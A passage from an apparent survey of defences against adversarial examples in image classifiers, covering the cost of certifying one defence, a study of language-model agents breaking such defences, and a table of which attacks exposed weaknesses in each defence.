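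Smoothing could in principle provide a guarantee for LM-CCA. Each noisy copy would need its own search, so 100,000 copies would require 1.1 million forward and a million backward passes for a single image. The network also wasn't trained on such noise, so it would probably misclassify many copies. We could then learn little about LM-CCA itself from a low certified accuracy, because LM-CCA may be robust even where smoothing fails to prove it.

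### Retests by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason many defences have never been independently retested. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language-model agents can break defences against adversarial examples without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences that experts had written up as clean exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in original code.

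Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in working with untidy research code, not only in designing the attack. The figures are from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

Anyone can verify an agent's successful attack by checking that the images stay within the budget and that the defence misclassifies them. A report of "no adversarial examples found" is much less informative. It is the same kind of evidence as a failed PGD-20 attack, so the agent's attack needs the same tests.

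### Tests run and tests missing

The table lists the main defences. "None published" in the third column means that nobody has shown the reported accuracy to be wrong, possibly only because nobody has tried.

| Defence | Tests by its developers | Tests that exposed a problem | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | Averaged iterative attack with few steps; transfer from the undefended network | Longer attack with repaired gradients: 0% at 0.031 | Nothing for the original version |
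| k-winners-take-all | Several white-box attacks; transfer | Gradient estimated over a wider region: 0% and 0.16% | Nothing for the networks tested |
| CAS | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, NAttack, AutoAttack, larger budgets, attack on the module | Attack on the first module: below plain adversarial training | AutoAttack on each output, with the target stated |
| CIFS | PGD and Carlini-Wagner with many loss weights; reduced AutoAttack | Comparison at the best epoch: almost no gain on CIFAR-10 | Full AutoAttack; attack that smooths the choice of classes |
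| Latent masking with an oracle | PGD-20 | None published | Mask chosen without the label; attack aimed at the mask |
| LM-CCA and LC-CCA | PGD-20 and PGD-40 | None published | Transfer, query attacks, AutoAttack, attack on the search, planted examples |
| Anti-adversary layer | AutoAttack, score-based queries, a weak label-only attack | RayS and transferred APGD: no gain | Nothing, since the labels don't change |
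| Hedge defence | Nine attacks on the static model; some on the full defence | APGD with BPDA and averaging: no gain | Attack through all 20 steps |
| Closed-loop control | Attack transferred from the static model | APGD with BPDA: 5.6% at 2/255 | Test on an adversarially trained network |
| MeanSparse | AutoAttack, black-box attacks, an adaptive attack | Adaptive attack: slightly lower accuracy | Adaptive attack by another group |
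| FSR | More steps, larger budgets, black-box attacks, AutoAttack | Retest with AutoAttack: smaller gain | Attack with a smoother mask on the backward pass |
| A3 | More steps, larger budgets, AutoAttack | AutoAttack: gain of 3.0 points instead of 9.5 | Transfer with the module switched off |
| Feature pattern consistency | PGD, AutoPGD, transfer, PIM, average gradient size | PIM: lower accuracy than under white-box attacks | AutoAttack; PGD on rescaled logits; share of zero gradients |
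| CRDR compression | White-box PGD with up to 400 steps; gradients from other realism settings | More steps: accuracy roughly halved at 4/255 | Equally long attacks on the defences compared with it |
| DRIFT | PGD and AutoAttack with averaging; finite differences; loss plot | 20 draws instead of 5: 19 points lower at 4/255 | Exact average over the four filters |
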